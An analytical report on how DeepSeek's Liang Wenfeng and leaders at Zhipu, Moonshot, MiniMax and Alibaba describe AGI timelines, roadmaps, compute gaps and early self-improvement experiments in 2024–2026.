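Liang Wenfeng has given a range for AGI only once, in July 2024, when he said it might take two, five or ten years. In an almost four-hour talk to investors in May 2026, he described a step-by-step route to AGI but gave no dates for the remaining steps. He rarely speaks in public, so most of what outsiders know comes from two interviews with one Chinese business outlet and an unofficial transcript of the investor meeting.

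### The interviews of 2023 and 2024

Both interviews were with 暗涌 (Waves), which belongs to the Chinese business news company 36Kr. In the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), from May 2023, Liang said "We're going to do AGI", starting with language models and then adding vision. He suspected that human thinking might be a process of weaving language in the head, in which case human-like AGI could come out of language models. He called this a conjecture he wanted to test, and gave no date.

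In the second interview, Waves asked him how long AGI would take. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an English translation, he answers that it "could be two, five, or ten years" and that it would in any case happen "in our lifetimes". The Chinese text in 暗涌 has the same numbers, with "possibly" (可能) before them but not before the part about lifetimes, so he was hedging about when AGI would come but not about whether it would.

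Counting from July 2024, Liang's three dates are July 2026, July 2029 and July 2034. The first has passed, and he was still describing AGI as a future goal two months before it. This is hardly a failed prediction, because he had said only that two years was possible. Liang was around 40 in 2024, so "our lifetimes" could extend into the 2060s.

He also said that DeepSeek's staff didn't agree on a roadmap, but that the company had bet on three things: mathematics and code, multimodality (working with images and sound as well as text), and natural language. He compared mathematics and code to Go, because a computer can check the results, so a model might reach a high level by teaching itself. The bet on mathematics and code has done very well, as the mathematical results of late 2026 show. He was less sure about multimodality and learning in the real world, which he said might also be necessary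 for AGI.

### How reliable is the leaked transcript?

The investor meeting took place in May 2026, during DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, and a transcript spread on the Chinese internet in July. 李 and 温 (2026) reported in National Business Daily, in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript as genuine. The news site Huxiu published a version dated 20 May, but warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that Huxiu had no recording to check it against. Software had transcribed the speech and AI had tidied up the text, so names and figures could be wrong. DeepSeek had still not officially confirmed the transcript in October, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

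The gist of the leak is probably right. A month earlier, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors in May. Individual words are less reliable. In the English version by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, Liang calls an "office" target fairly certain and a "MIS" target less so. A note explains "MIS" as DeepSeek's training software, but the passage makes much more sense if he was talking about catching up with two Anthropic models, Opus and the larger Mythos.

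Another possible error affects the forecast itself. Liang seems to say that "general intelligence" will be easy once AI can keep learning, and that building it by hand now would be tiring and labour-intensive. He had said almost exactly this about robots earlier in the meeting. The investor had also just asked whether DeepSeek would go on to build general intelligence, which is an odd question because AGI is already the company's goal. Both men may well have said "embodied intelligence", the usual Chinese term for AI in robots, in which case Liang's boldest remark about AGI was actually about robots doing housework.

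### The staircase

Liang described AI's progress as a staircase, with language models at the bottom and each step using the ones below it. *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a collection of his remarks published by Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, lists the remaining steps in order.

| Step | What it adds | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | The model works through a problem in writing before it answers | 2025 |
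| Agents | The model uses that reasoning to carry out long tasks | 2026 |
| Continual learning | The model keeps learning from its work | No date |
| Self-iteration | The model develops its own next version | No date; gradual and perhaps long |
| Robots | AI does physical work, such as housework and care for the elderly | No date |

Liang said chain-of-thought reasoning had made AI better than the best people at competition mathematics and programming but had not produced AGI. He expects agents to fall short in the same way, solving every problem within their reach but still not replacing an employee.

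Liang's explanation is that AI lacks an employee's background knowledge. A new employee needs about two months to get to know a company. After that, a manager can say "call Xiao Wang over" and the employee knows who that is. An AI has to be told who Xiao Wang is, what their job is and where to find them. Liang thinks AI already outperforms people when somebody gives it complete context and instructions, but nobody can write down everything an employee knows. An AI that could spend two months learning the company, as a person does, wouldn't need all of that written down.

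This explains well why capable models often disappoint at work, but continual learning can't be the only thing missing, because the models that miscounted coffee mugs had all the context they needed.

Liang thinks a model that learned continually could do everything people can do, including AI research, so it could build its own successor. He called this step a singularity, then took the word back, saying it would be gradual.

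He didn't say which step counts as AGI. At one point he said AGI must at least be able to learn continually, and at another that he would want it to build the next version of the model. By either standard, AGI would arrive before capable robots. By Suleyman's December 2024 definition, which included physical labour, it wouldn't arrive until the last step.

Liang named chain-of-thought reasoning as the step for 2025 and agents as the step for 2026, but he didn't assign continual learning to 2027 or self-iteration to 2028. There is no reason to expect the steps to be evenly spaced. Researchers already knew how to build reasoning models and agents when he assigned each to a year.

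### Why robots come last

Liang chose this order because it lets AI do more of the work. The Low Down quotes him as saying that DeepSeek builds each model first of all to help its own staff, who can then develop the next one sooner, and that this is "the fastest route to AGI". He said the models didn't yet work on their own but were already very useful alongside people. Building robots now would take a great deal of data and labour, but if DeepSeek waits until models can improve themselves, the models can do most of that work.

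Liang said that world models, which LeCun would put first, had little to do with the upper limit of intelligence at this stage and that DeepSeek wouldn't work on them. He had also become less interested in multimodality, one of his three bets in 2024. He now called it a component, like search, which DeepSeek would build but which wasn't part of the main route. He argued that although a model without vision can't do certain tasks, researchers can still use it to test whether a training method works.

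It should eventually become clear whether Liang or LeCun is right. Liang will have been right about the order if AI can run a research laboratory before it can clear a dinner table, but if research turns out to need the kind of physical understanding that LeCun describes, DeepSeek will have to go back and develop it.

### Gradual but non-linear

An investor asked whether AGI would arrive without any critical point. Liang agreed there was none, but said progress might become non-linear because AI can speed up AI research.

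Both can be true. Suppose the next version of a model takes 12 months to develop and each later version takes 20 percent less time than the one before. There is no moment at which anything suddenly changes. Three versions take 29 months instead of 36, which outsiders might not even notice, but ten versions take 54 months instead of 120. In principle, the time for any number of versions never exceeds

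$$12 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = \frac{12}{1-0.8} = 60\ \text{months}.$$

In practice something would slow this down, probably a shortage of chips in DeepSeek's case. If half of development time goes on experiments that can't run faster on the available hardware, even an AI that did all the other work instantly would only double the speed of development. Liang said a shortage of computing power was already limiting how many experiments his researchers could run.

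One of his engineers expects the human share of the work to shrink soon. In September 2026, Shengyu Liu, who developed a core component of DeepSeek's V4.1 model, wrote that AI would match his coding ability within months, according to Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year*. He thought he would probably still have a job but might have to do different work. Liu builds the systems that machine learning runs on, so an AI as good as he is would be a real help in building its successor, though people would still have to give it background, such as who a particular person is.

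### The dates he didn't give

Investors asked Liang about dates at least three times. When one asked for a timeline for continual learning, he said only that it had many possible solutions and that the whole world was researching it. Another asked what was hardest about it and when someone would solve it. Liang answered that nobody had found a method that really worked, and that DeepSeek had promising ideas but none had worked yet.

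The third question was how long AGI would take and whether Chinese hardware could catch up by then. Liang answered the hardware part. He expected a shortage of manufacturing capacity to hold China back through 2028, but doubted it still would in five years. He also thought Chinese companies could match foreign models within a year or two, perhaps in 2026. But he added that this was not yet AGI, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

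His reluctance fits the way DeepSeek works on continual learning. He compared research on it to a lucky dip, which anyone can enter but nobody can be sure of winning. The research needs ideas more than chips or full-time staff. About half of his core researchers were instead labelling training data, which improves the present kind of model. DeepSeek would probably use its best people differently if it expected to solve continual learning within months.

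Liang was much more confident that DeepSeek would eventually achieve AGI. He said it definitely would as long as the team stayed together, and that any other difficulty would delay it by six months or a year at most. This is hard to reconcile with his other answers, because if nobody knows how to solve continual learning, he can't know that a setback would last only a year. He had just called keeping the team together the company's one essential interest, so he may have been explaining his priorities more than making a forecast.

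DeepSeek's founder said a model would have to learn continually before it deserved to be called the next generation, and that until then the company could only make its models cheaper, faster and somewhat better.

### How far behind is DeepSeek?

Liang gave several figures for the gap with the United States in a single answer. He began with 12 months, changed this to 12 to 18 months and then to 6 to 12, and summed it up as two years behind with one-twentieth of the computing power. A moment later he said one to two years. His goal was to cut the gap to six or even three months while still using a fraction of the American computing power.

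The one-twentieth figure partly reflects DeepSeek's delay, not just its efficiency, because better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given result. If the requirement falls 20-fold in two years, a company two years behind can match the leader's earlier result with a twentieth of the computing power. At that rate, a company six months behind would need about 47 percent, and one three months behind about 69 percent. To follow three months behind with a fifth of the leader's computing power, DeepSeek would have to be about 3.4 times as efficient as its American rivals. The goal would be easier if DeepSeek is now only one year behind, because the requirement would then be falling faster, but Liang's figures are too imprecise to establish the length of the delay.

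He was more specific about hardware, saying DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He said the largest foreign models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the largest Chinese ones used tens of billions. With the same training data, a model that uses 800 billion needs 16 times as much computation as one that uses 50 billion.

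Training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting any used for research. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000, or 8 percent of the Huawei chips needed, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. 李 and 温 report that Liang told investors DeepSeek couldn't afford to train such a model even if it spent all the money from the fundraising. He hoped to start training a model that used about 150 billion parameters per token by the end of 2026 at the earliest.

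These figures don't imply a date for AGI, because nobody knows how much computing power continual learning will need. But Liang said he saw no limit yet to the gains from larger models. He said people in Silicon Valley who talked about reaching a limit were describing a problem that Chinese companies were still too small to have.

### Does a follower want a long race?

ChinaTalk points out that a company that is behind has an incentive to hope the race is far from over. If AGI were two years away, DeepSeek would probably lose, since it expected to be short of chips for longer than that. A distant AGI also suited what Liang was asking of his investors. He told them that the money in today's products was like sesame seeds compared with the watermelons to come, and that it was much too early for DeepSeek to focus on making money.

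But he didn't tell them that AGI was distant. He said that neither he nor anyone else knew how to solve the next problem, which is an unusual admission for someone raising money. He had been just as vague in 2024, when he had no plans to raise any. He also risked his own money on the project, contributing 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, according to Sinocism (2026).

If he had only wanted to reassure investors, he would also have left out his belief that AI will speed up AI research, because it is bad news for a company that is behind. If each model helps to build the next, the companies with the best models will speed up first, and a delay of one or two years could put DeepSeek at a growing disadvantage.

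Liang's claim that there is no critical point is easier to doubt. A gradual transition gives latecomers time to copy the leaders, and DeepSeek needs that time more than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Liang may be right, but he gave investors no evidence for this claim, and being wrong about it would hurt DeepSeek more than being wrong about any other part of his forecast.

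## What horizons do Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese startups give?

The leaders of China's other AI startups are even more reluctant than Liang Wenfeng to say when AGI will arrive. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has talked about 2030, but mostly to point out what AI would still be bad at by then. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot hopes the climb towards AGI never ends. MiniMax, a Shanghai startup, gives the shortest horizon for any kind of human-level work, but it covers only office work.

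### Zhipu before its listing

Zhang considered superintelligence too vague a concept for a specific timeline, according to Reuters' *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. He was speaking on 30 September 2025, the day Zhipu released its GLM-4.6 model and a week after OpenAI's Sam Altman said superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang said that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean "surpassing humans in one or several aspects" while AI probably still fell far short in many others.

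The first half of this is barely a forecast, since computers surpassed people in one aspect, chess, in the 1990s. The second half is more informative, because if AI is still far behind people in many areas in 2030, it won't be superintelligent in the usual sense and may not even be AGI.

Zhang told the founder of Xueqiu, a Chinese platform for investors, that the main bottleneck for AI changes over time, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. Many people first thought better algorithms would lead straight to AGI, and later worried that the internet would run out of usable data. If the bottleneck keeps changing, a forecast based on only one bottleneck, such as Musk's hardware-based forecast, is likely to be wrong.

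Zhipu was preparing to go public when Zhang made his remarks about 2030, and it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Asia Business Outlook reports that it raised $558 million, about twelve times its 2024 revenue of $44.6 million. Zhang's pitch was mainly commercial: he argued that Chinese AI companies had to build industrial-strength systems for businesses or become obsolete, and that partners wanted products they could deploy, not just papers. AGI was still central to the company's image, and the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) calls Zhipu the world's first listed company centred on AGI.

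Two days after the listing, Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, called AGI "very long-term" and said this was exactly why it was worth investing in, as translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Investors had a business to support work toward AGI, but no date for its arrival.

### What Tang Jie promised in July

By July 2026 Zhipu's market value had risen about tenfold. On 9 July it raised HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares and said it would spend the money by the end of 2027, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山* (2026). Two days later Tang sent staff a letter, which 华尔街见闻's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) published in full. He wrote that Zhipu would spend the next two years aiming for "the next high ground" on the way to AGI instead of short-term income. Jiang's *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (2026) reported that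 the shares rose while other Chinese technology stocks fell.

Tang's letter also gives the strictest definition of AGI discussed so far. He defines it as the sum of all human intelligence, "not the wisdom of one genius", and says the only test of whether it has been reached is whether it can create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. A machine as good as Einstein could pass that test and still fall far short of the definition, because Einstein was only one genius.

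He named three mountains that AI must cross first:

- Long tasks, which take weeks, months or years of planning and work.
- Autonomous groups of agents that work together around the clock. Tang thinks they could eventually run a company without any people.
- Self-evolution, in which a model writes its own code, produces its own data and trains itself.

Tang gave no date for crossing any of them. The two years refer to a spending plan, which Zhipu could complete on schedule without reaching AGI. He ended by saying that anything short of the summit is failure, but without a deadline nobody can establish that Zhipu has failed.

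The letter contains one calculation that shows how far off his AGI might be. Tang cites a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, for a scenario in which the number of AGI systems running worldwide grows tenfold a year and reaches 100 million after five years. That implies 1,000 at the start. If each thinks a hundred times as efficiently as a person, together they do the thinking of

$$10^{8} \times 100 = 10^{10}\ \text{people},$$

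or slightly more than the world's population. Tang uses the scenario to explain how AGI leads to superintelligence. By his own definition, though, this is roughly the point at which AGI arrives, five years after the first thousand systems that most people would already call AGI. In January he had used the words almost the other way round, when he said that "superintelligence" might mean exceeding people in certain areas.

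### The smallest loop

In September Zhipu raised another 33.5 billion yuan and assigned 60 percent of it to self-improvement. A week later Tang wrote that the company was still far from that goal but that "the smallest loop already exists", according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). In two weeks, agents running on Zhipu's own models had roughly tripled the amount of work its cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips could handle.

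One agent found out why a certain kind of data transfer never overlapped with other work, and cut its overhead from over 30 percent to under 1 percent. Gains like this help the loop only up to a point. Faster servers leave more chips free to train the next model, but they don't make the current one smarter, and once an overhead is down to 1 percent there is almost nothing left to save. People still set the goals, built the tests the agents used to find out what had gone wrong, and reviewed every risky change.

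By November, Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warning that it could make AI harder for people to oversee (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). He still gave no date.

### Moonshot's mountain

Yang Zhilin describes the pursuit of AGI as climbing an unknown snowy mountain. "Maybe this snow mountain has no end," he said in an interview quoted in The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*. "I don't know. I hope it has no end." He expects progress to come piecemeal, and compares AI to the steam engine, which developed quickly but took a century to reorganise the economy.

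Yang compares AI progress to climbing a mountain that may have no summit, so his forecast has no arrival date to miss. It also gives no estimate of when AI will reach human level, which could happen even if progress never ended.

The closest he has come to a timetable is an account of how researchers train models. At a forum in Beijing in March 2026, he divided the work into three stages, according to 财联社's *月之暗面杨植麟：大模型训练进入第三个阶段* (2026). In 2023 and 2024, developers used naturally occurring data and human labels. In 2025, they used tasks people chose because a computer could check the answers. From 2026, he said, AI would increasingly lead the research, which would gradually speed up (新浪网's *月之暗面创始人杨植麟：AI研究进入AI主导阶段，大模型训练将迎来新阶段* (2026) uses "AI-led" in its headline). Zhipu's experience six months later suggests that "led" was too strong, at least for that company.

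Yang is more definite about why Moonshot should continue. In January 2026, quoting a conversation with the company's model, Kimi, he said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. This is an argument against abandoning AGI permanently, which few people propose. It is much weaker against slowing down, because if the pursuit of AGI really has no end, a five-year pause would leave just as much to achieve.

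In November 2026, Yang called AI an amplifier of human civilisation and a huge lever. When an interviewer asked whether it could also destroy civilisation, he replied that one can't say the risk doesn't exist, according to 新浪财经's *杨植麟称AI是文明放大器，风险不能说不存在* (2026). Unlike Musk, he didn't give a figure for the risk.

Moonshot was trying to join Zhipu on the Hong Kong stock exchange by then. In September, 字母榜's *杨植麟即将拿到大结果* (2026) relayed a report that Moonshot had filed confidentially for a listing, which the company would not confirm. Yang's remarks in November show no sign that the filing led him to promise AGI sooner.

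### MiniMax's five levels

MiniMax, which also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, says it has defined AGI since its founding as an agent that can pass "generalized Turing Tests". The agent would have to pass for human in images, video and sound as well as text. Xue (2026), a company vice-president, explained this definition at the Shanghai Forum that spring and set out five levels of development.

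| Level | What AI can do | Progress, according to Xue |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Chat and answer simple questions | Reached with ChatGPT |
| L2 | Reason through a question before answering | Reached in 2025 |
| L3 | Plan a task and deliver the finished result, as a person would | Very close in coding, approaching in other fields |
| L4 | Innovate | No date |
| L5 | Run a complex organisation, like the chief executive of a group of companies | No date |

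Xue didn't say which level counts as AGI, and it isn't clear from the definition. An L2 AI could be a convincing companion on a video call, while an L4 AI that made discoveries might be recognizable as an AI within a minute of conversation.

The levels may also not arrive in order. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results from October 2026 look like innovation, or L4, but models were still failing at simple tasks an L3 agent would need to do reliably. Tang and Xue disagree about the order. Tang puts agents that run a company before AI that develops itself, whereas Xue expects an L4 model to help design its successor and puts running an organisation last.

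Xue did give a horizon of one to two years for office work. He said that models had passed a threshold in coding at the end of 2025, after which better models helped to build better models, and he expected a similar effect in office work. Models would then quickly reach "top-notch professional capabilities" wherever the necessary context was online. That points to between spring 2027 and spring 2028, close to Suleyman's forecast. But the comparison with coding is weak, because making better slides, unlike writing better code, can't do much to speed up the development of the next model. Models may well get better at office work soon, but that would be because they had improved in general.

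For all this, Xue said that MiniMax's mission was not to build a superintelligent machine but to share the benefits of AI with everyone.

### What the AGI-Next speakers expected

Several of these people spoke on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a meeting in Beijing that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted, but DeepSeek sent nobody. Tang and Yang Zhilin gave talks, as did Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. Tang and Lin then joined a panel with Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent.

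The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panel what would follow current training methods. All four panelists answered the same question in front of their competitors, which makes their answers easier to compare than those from separate interviews.

Tang was the boldest, saying a new paradigm would "definitely" emerge in 2026, perhaps in continual learning or memory, because the old approach was becoming inefficient. A company could increase its training data from 30 to 100 terabytes, he said, and spend one or two billion but gain very little. He hoped Zhipu would make the breakthrough but admitted it might not.

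With a few weeks of 2026 left, it is hard to say he was right. In his July letter, he treats memory and continual learning as problems that no longer need a new paradigm, because longer inputs approximate memory and frequent new models approximate continual learning. But frequent releases don't let any one model learn on the job, which is the ability Liang thinks is missing.

Yao thought self-learning had already begun in 2025 and would develop gradually. His examples were the coding company Cursor, which retrained its models on users' data every few hours, and Anthropic's Claude, which he said had written 95 percent of its own project's code. He also asked what would convince people if a company announced in 2027 that its model could teach itself. The model might run a profitable trading system or solve a scientific problem that people had been unable to solve, but nobody had agreed on a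 test, which is also true of most claims about AGI.

Lin expected less and thought AI was at least a year from having memory that makes it feel like a real person. He thought the technology was improving steadily, even though its progress felt exponential to users. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he said AI might handle tasks confined to a screen within the year, but combining agents with robots would produce more exciting work over the next three to five years. For Lin, the point of AGI is to solve rare problems, such as one a user can't find help with after searching everywhere. This goal is appealing but hard to measure because the supply of rare problems is endless.

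Yang Qiang proposed his own four-stage scale, based on whether people or AI set an agent's goals and plan its work. He placed current agents at the first stage, where people do both, while at the last stage the AI does both. The scale measures independence more than ability, so a mediocre agent could reach the last stage if its owner let it choose its own goals.

### Who leads and when AGI arrives

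In his talk, Tang warned against being misled by the success of China's open models. He pointed out that OpenAI and its American rivals mostly keep their models closed, and said the gap with the United States "might still be widening". Geopolitechs gives a milder version of the remark, that the gap "may not have narrowed".

Five months later Tang sounded much more confident. After Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did well in an international ranking, someone on X asked when China would have a rival to Anthropic's Fable 5. Musk suggested the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*). His deadline is the end of December 2026. GLM-5.2 gave him some reason to change his mind, though his January warning was partly about American work that rankings can't show. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so a Chinese model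 could match Fable 5 and still be behind.

Li also asked the AGI-Next panel how likely the world's leading AI company was to be Chinese in three to five years, or between January 2029 and January 2031. Yao thought the chance was quite high, because Chinese teams quickly copy and improve anything shown to be possible. He added that they would need better access to chipmaking equipment, a stronger business market and more people willing to take risks. Lin said 20 percent and called even that very optimistic. He estimated that American companies had 10 to 100 times as much computing power and spent much of it on the next generation of research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve existing customers. Tang and Yang Qiang were hopeful but gave no figure.

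These odds are about who will lead, not when AGI will arrive. Li's question set the three-to-five-year period, and a Chinese company could be ahead in 2030 whether or not anyone had built AGI, so Lin's 20 percent doesn't show when Lin expects AGI.

The table separates the dates these speakers gave from their levels and from what they left undated. Zhipu's language became more ambitious after it raised money. It adopted a harder definition of AGI and a larger research budget but did not give an earlier date.

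| Speaker | Date given | Levels or stages | Left undated | Listing or funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, September 2025 | 2030, with AI ahead of people only in some areas | None | Superintelligence, as too vague | Before the listing |
| Tang, January 2026 | A new paradigm in 2026 | None | AGI, "very long-term" | Two days after the listing |
| Tang, June 2026 | A Chinese match for Fable before 2027 | None | AGI | Before the July share sale; more confident about the gap |
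| Tang, July 2026 | A research plan to mid-2028 | Three mountains | AGI | Two days after the share sale; stricter definition |
| Tang, September 2026 | None | "Smallest loop" of self-improvement | Full self-improvement | A week after new funding; 60 percent goes to self-improvement |
| Yang Zhilin, March 2026 | AI research speeds up from 2026 | Three stages of training | AGI | Before the reported filing |
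| Yang Zhilin, November 2026 | None | None | AGI | After the reported filing; no clear change |
| Xue, spring 2026 | Professional-level office work by 2027 or 2028 | L1 to L5 | L4, L5 and AGI | After the listing |
| Lin, January 2026 | Screen tasks perhaps in 2026; human-like memory in 2027 at the earliest | None | AGI | None |
| Yao, January 2026 | Self-learning began in 2025 | None | AGI | None |
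| Yang Qiang, January 2026 | None | Four stages of agents | All later stages | None |

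## What do Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent say about AGI and superintelligence?

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made AGI the company's main AI goal in February 2025. Seven months later he called it "inevitable" and said it was only a step towards superintelligence. He has given dates for data centres but not for AGI or superintelligence. Robin Li of Baidu said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. Pony Ma of Tencent has argued that it matters little who reaches it a month early.

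### How AGI became Alibaba's first goal

At Alibaba's annual Apsara cloud conference in Hangzhou in September 2024, Wu said the shift to AGI was still at an early stage. According to 钱江晚报 (2024), he thought true AGI would need models with broader knowledge and more complex reasoning, and that competing at the frontier would cost billions or tens of billions of dollars.

He went further on an earnings call on 20 February 2025, where Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "Our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI." His prepared remarks, which Alibaba (2025) published, didn't mention AGI. AGI came up in the question session, where the first analyst asked how much Alibaba would spend and how that would affect its profits.

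Wu's reason was that if somebody achieved AGI, the AI industry would "very likely become the world's largest industry", according to Alibaba's account of the call. This claim is about AGI's value and doesn't imply a date for its arrival. Alibaba's shares rose as much as 11 percent that day, but the company had also reported good results.

Later that month Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI infrastructure over three years. According to the call transcript in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Alibaba had 378.5 billion yuan in net cash at the end of 2024, so it could have paid for nearly the whole plan from that cash without first persuading investors that AGI was close.

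Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, described a slightly different aim in April. Fortune reported that he told staff the company was trying to make machines understand people and "do things we can't", rather than make them more like people. By that standard, a machine could succeed without having the full range of human abilities.

### The three stages

Wu set out his roadmap in a speech at the next Apsara conference, on 24 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives the speech in English. Wu defined AGI as a system with "human-like general cognitive abilities" and said it was meant to free people from 80 percent of routine work. He said superintelligence would go beyond human cognition and be able to improve itself.

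In the first stage, AI learns from people. The internet had put nearly all human knowledge into digital form, and language models learned from it to converse, answer questions and reason in several steps. Wu said that in about three years AI had gone from high-school level to PhD level and won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In the second stage, AI acts to assist people. A person sets a goal, and the AI divides it into steps and carries them out with software or physical devices. Wu said this was "the stage we are in today", although agents still mostly did short, standard tasks. He expected better coding to change that, because an agent that can write software can build whatever tool it lacks. He called this a necessary step toward AGI.

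In the third stage, AI improves itself and surpasses people. Wu said this required self-learning, in which models build their own training systems, improve their data and redesign themselves. He said it also required raw data from the physical world. He argued that AI had advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and coding because people had created those fields and written everything down. In most other fields, it had only people's summaries to learn from.

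Wu gave the example of a car company deciding what to build next year. Its managers rely on surveys and meetings, and an AI that reads the surveys gets the same second-hand information. He thought an AI with all the data from the cars themselves could design a far better car. This is plausible for brakes or batteries, but records of how people drive today's cars may not show whether they would buy a new kind of car, which the company can at least ask them in a survey.

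Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek puts these steps in the opposite order, with self-improvement before robots. Wu said AI needs contact with the physical world to surpass people, which is closer to LeCun's view.

### Where is AGI on the roadmap?

Wu didn't say in his September speech which stage would bring AGI. In November 2025, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, he listed the stages as the emergence of intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, according to zhangxinyue (2025). If the second stage is AGI, and AI was already in that stage in September, then AGI had already arrived. But in September he spoke of AGI as still to be achieved. He probably meant that the second stage leads to AGI, but someone could quote him accurately to argue either that AGI has arrived or that it hasn't.

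He based his claim that AGI "now appears inevitable" on the speed of recent progress and the amount of investment in AI. He said the world had invested more than $400 billion in AI over the previous year and would invest more than $4 trillion over the next five. Investment on that scale makes AGI more likely, but it doesn't show that the methods being funded will produce it. Because the claim has no date, it is consistent with AGI arriving as late as 2060, and only a permanent failure to build AGI could refute it.

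| Said | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure | Within three years |
| September 2025 | Stage two, acting to assist people | "Today" |
| September 2025 | Stage three, self-improvement beyond people | None |
| September 2025 | AGI, "inevitable" | None |
| September 2025 | Superintelligence | None |
| September 2025 | Data centres use ten times as much energy as in 2022 | 2032 |
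| September 2026 | Data centres exceed 20 gigawatts | 2032 |
| September 2026 | Machines do 1,000 times as much thinking as people | None |

Wu linked the energy plan to superintelligence, saying this level of investment would help "welcome the era of ASI". He gave 2032 only as a date for electricity use, not for the arrival of superintelligence.

The energy figure is also more modest than the rest of the speech. Tenfold growth over ten years is about 26 percent a year, whereas Wu said that token use was doubling every two to three months, which is at least 16-fold a year. More efficient chips and models would account for some of the difference, but he can't have arrived at the 2032 figure by extending the trend in tokens.

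Life with superintelligence as he pictured it would take far more power. He imagined that each person might one day have the equivalent of 100 GPUs (the chips that run most AI) working around the clock. If each GPU needs about a kilowatt, including cooling, 20 gigawatts would run 20 million of them, enough for 200,000 people. Giving 100 to everyone in China would take about 140,000 gigawatts, roughly 40 times the world's average electricity use. Chips would have to do far more work per watt before many people could live as he described.

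### A thousand times as much thinking

At Apsara in September 2026, Wu talked less about the road to superintelligence and more about selling intelligence as a commodity. 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) contrasts this with his message of a year earlier, that AGI was only the start. He now said that machines did less than 3 percent as much thinking as people, and that they would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much. The increase would be at least

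$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.03} \approx 33{,}000\ \text{times}.$$

People would then do about a thousandth of all thinking, which is why he also said that machines would handle 99.9 percent of it. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports that the machines' share could grow tens of thousands of times, but a share can't exceed 100 percent, so the growth is in the amount of thinking.

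The English and Chinese accounts also differ in certainty. The English press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026) quotes Wu as saying "if that volume eventually scales", while 李's *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (2026) says that it will. Neither gives a date. Machine thinking would take 15 years to increase 33,000-fold if it doubled every year, and nine and a half if it tripled.

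This wouldn't be a forecast of AGI even if it had a date. Wu compared thinking to physical work, 99.9 percent of which he said machines already do. But they do it with diggers, pumps and lorries, none of which has the range of a human body. Machines could likewise do nearly all the world's thinking with many specialised systems and no general one. Much of that thinking could also be routine work, such as chatbots rewriting emails, which adds to the total without leading to discoveries.

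Wu also expected the quality to rise, and said every specialised field could have millions of AI scientists and experts. *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (山竹, 2026) explains that human experts are few and take a long time to train, so problems with an uncertain payoff, such as rare diseases, get little attention. Cheap expert thinking would make them worth working on. This requires AI as good as a specialist in each field, which is much harder to achieve than a large volume of tokens.

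Superintelligence was still part of Alibaba's plans. 李 reports that the company was already training its next model, Qwen4, and planned to expand the later Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters in order to "move towards ASI". Alibaba gave no date by which these or any later models would be superintelligent.

Zheng Bo, a scientist and vice-president in Alibaba's AI group, gave a date for something less ambitious than AGI. According to 北京商报, Zheng predicted that within three years, or by September 2029, a single model would be able to generate images, video and music and also understand the world. The generation claim is easy to check, but "understand the world" could mean anything from describing a photograph to the kind of prediction LeCun wants.

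### Has the third stage begun?

Alibaba also reported that its Qwen3.8-Max model had helped improve itself. The model used logs and user feedback to find its own weaknesses, then created training data, designed experiments and worked out what had gone wrong. It tested the data on smaller models first. The process ran automatically for more than a month and completed 33 useful rounds.

This is an early form of self-learning, as Wu describes it in his third stage. But the model learned from digital records and had no new access to the physical world, which counts against his view of what that stage needs. On this point, the result fits Liang's order better than Wu's.

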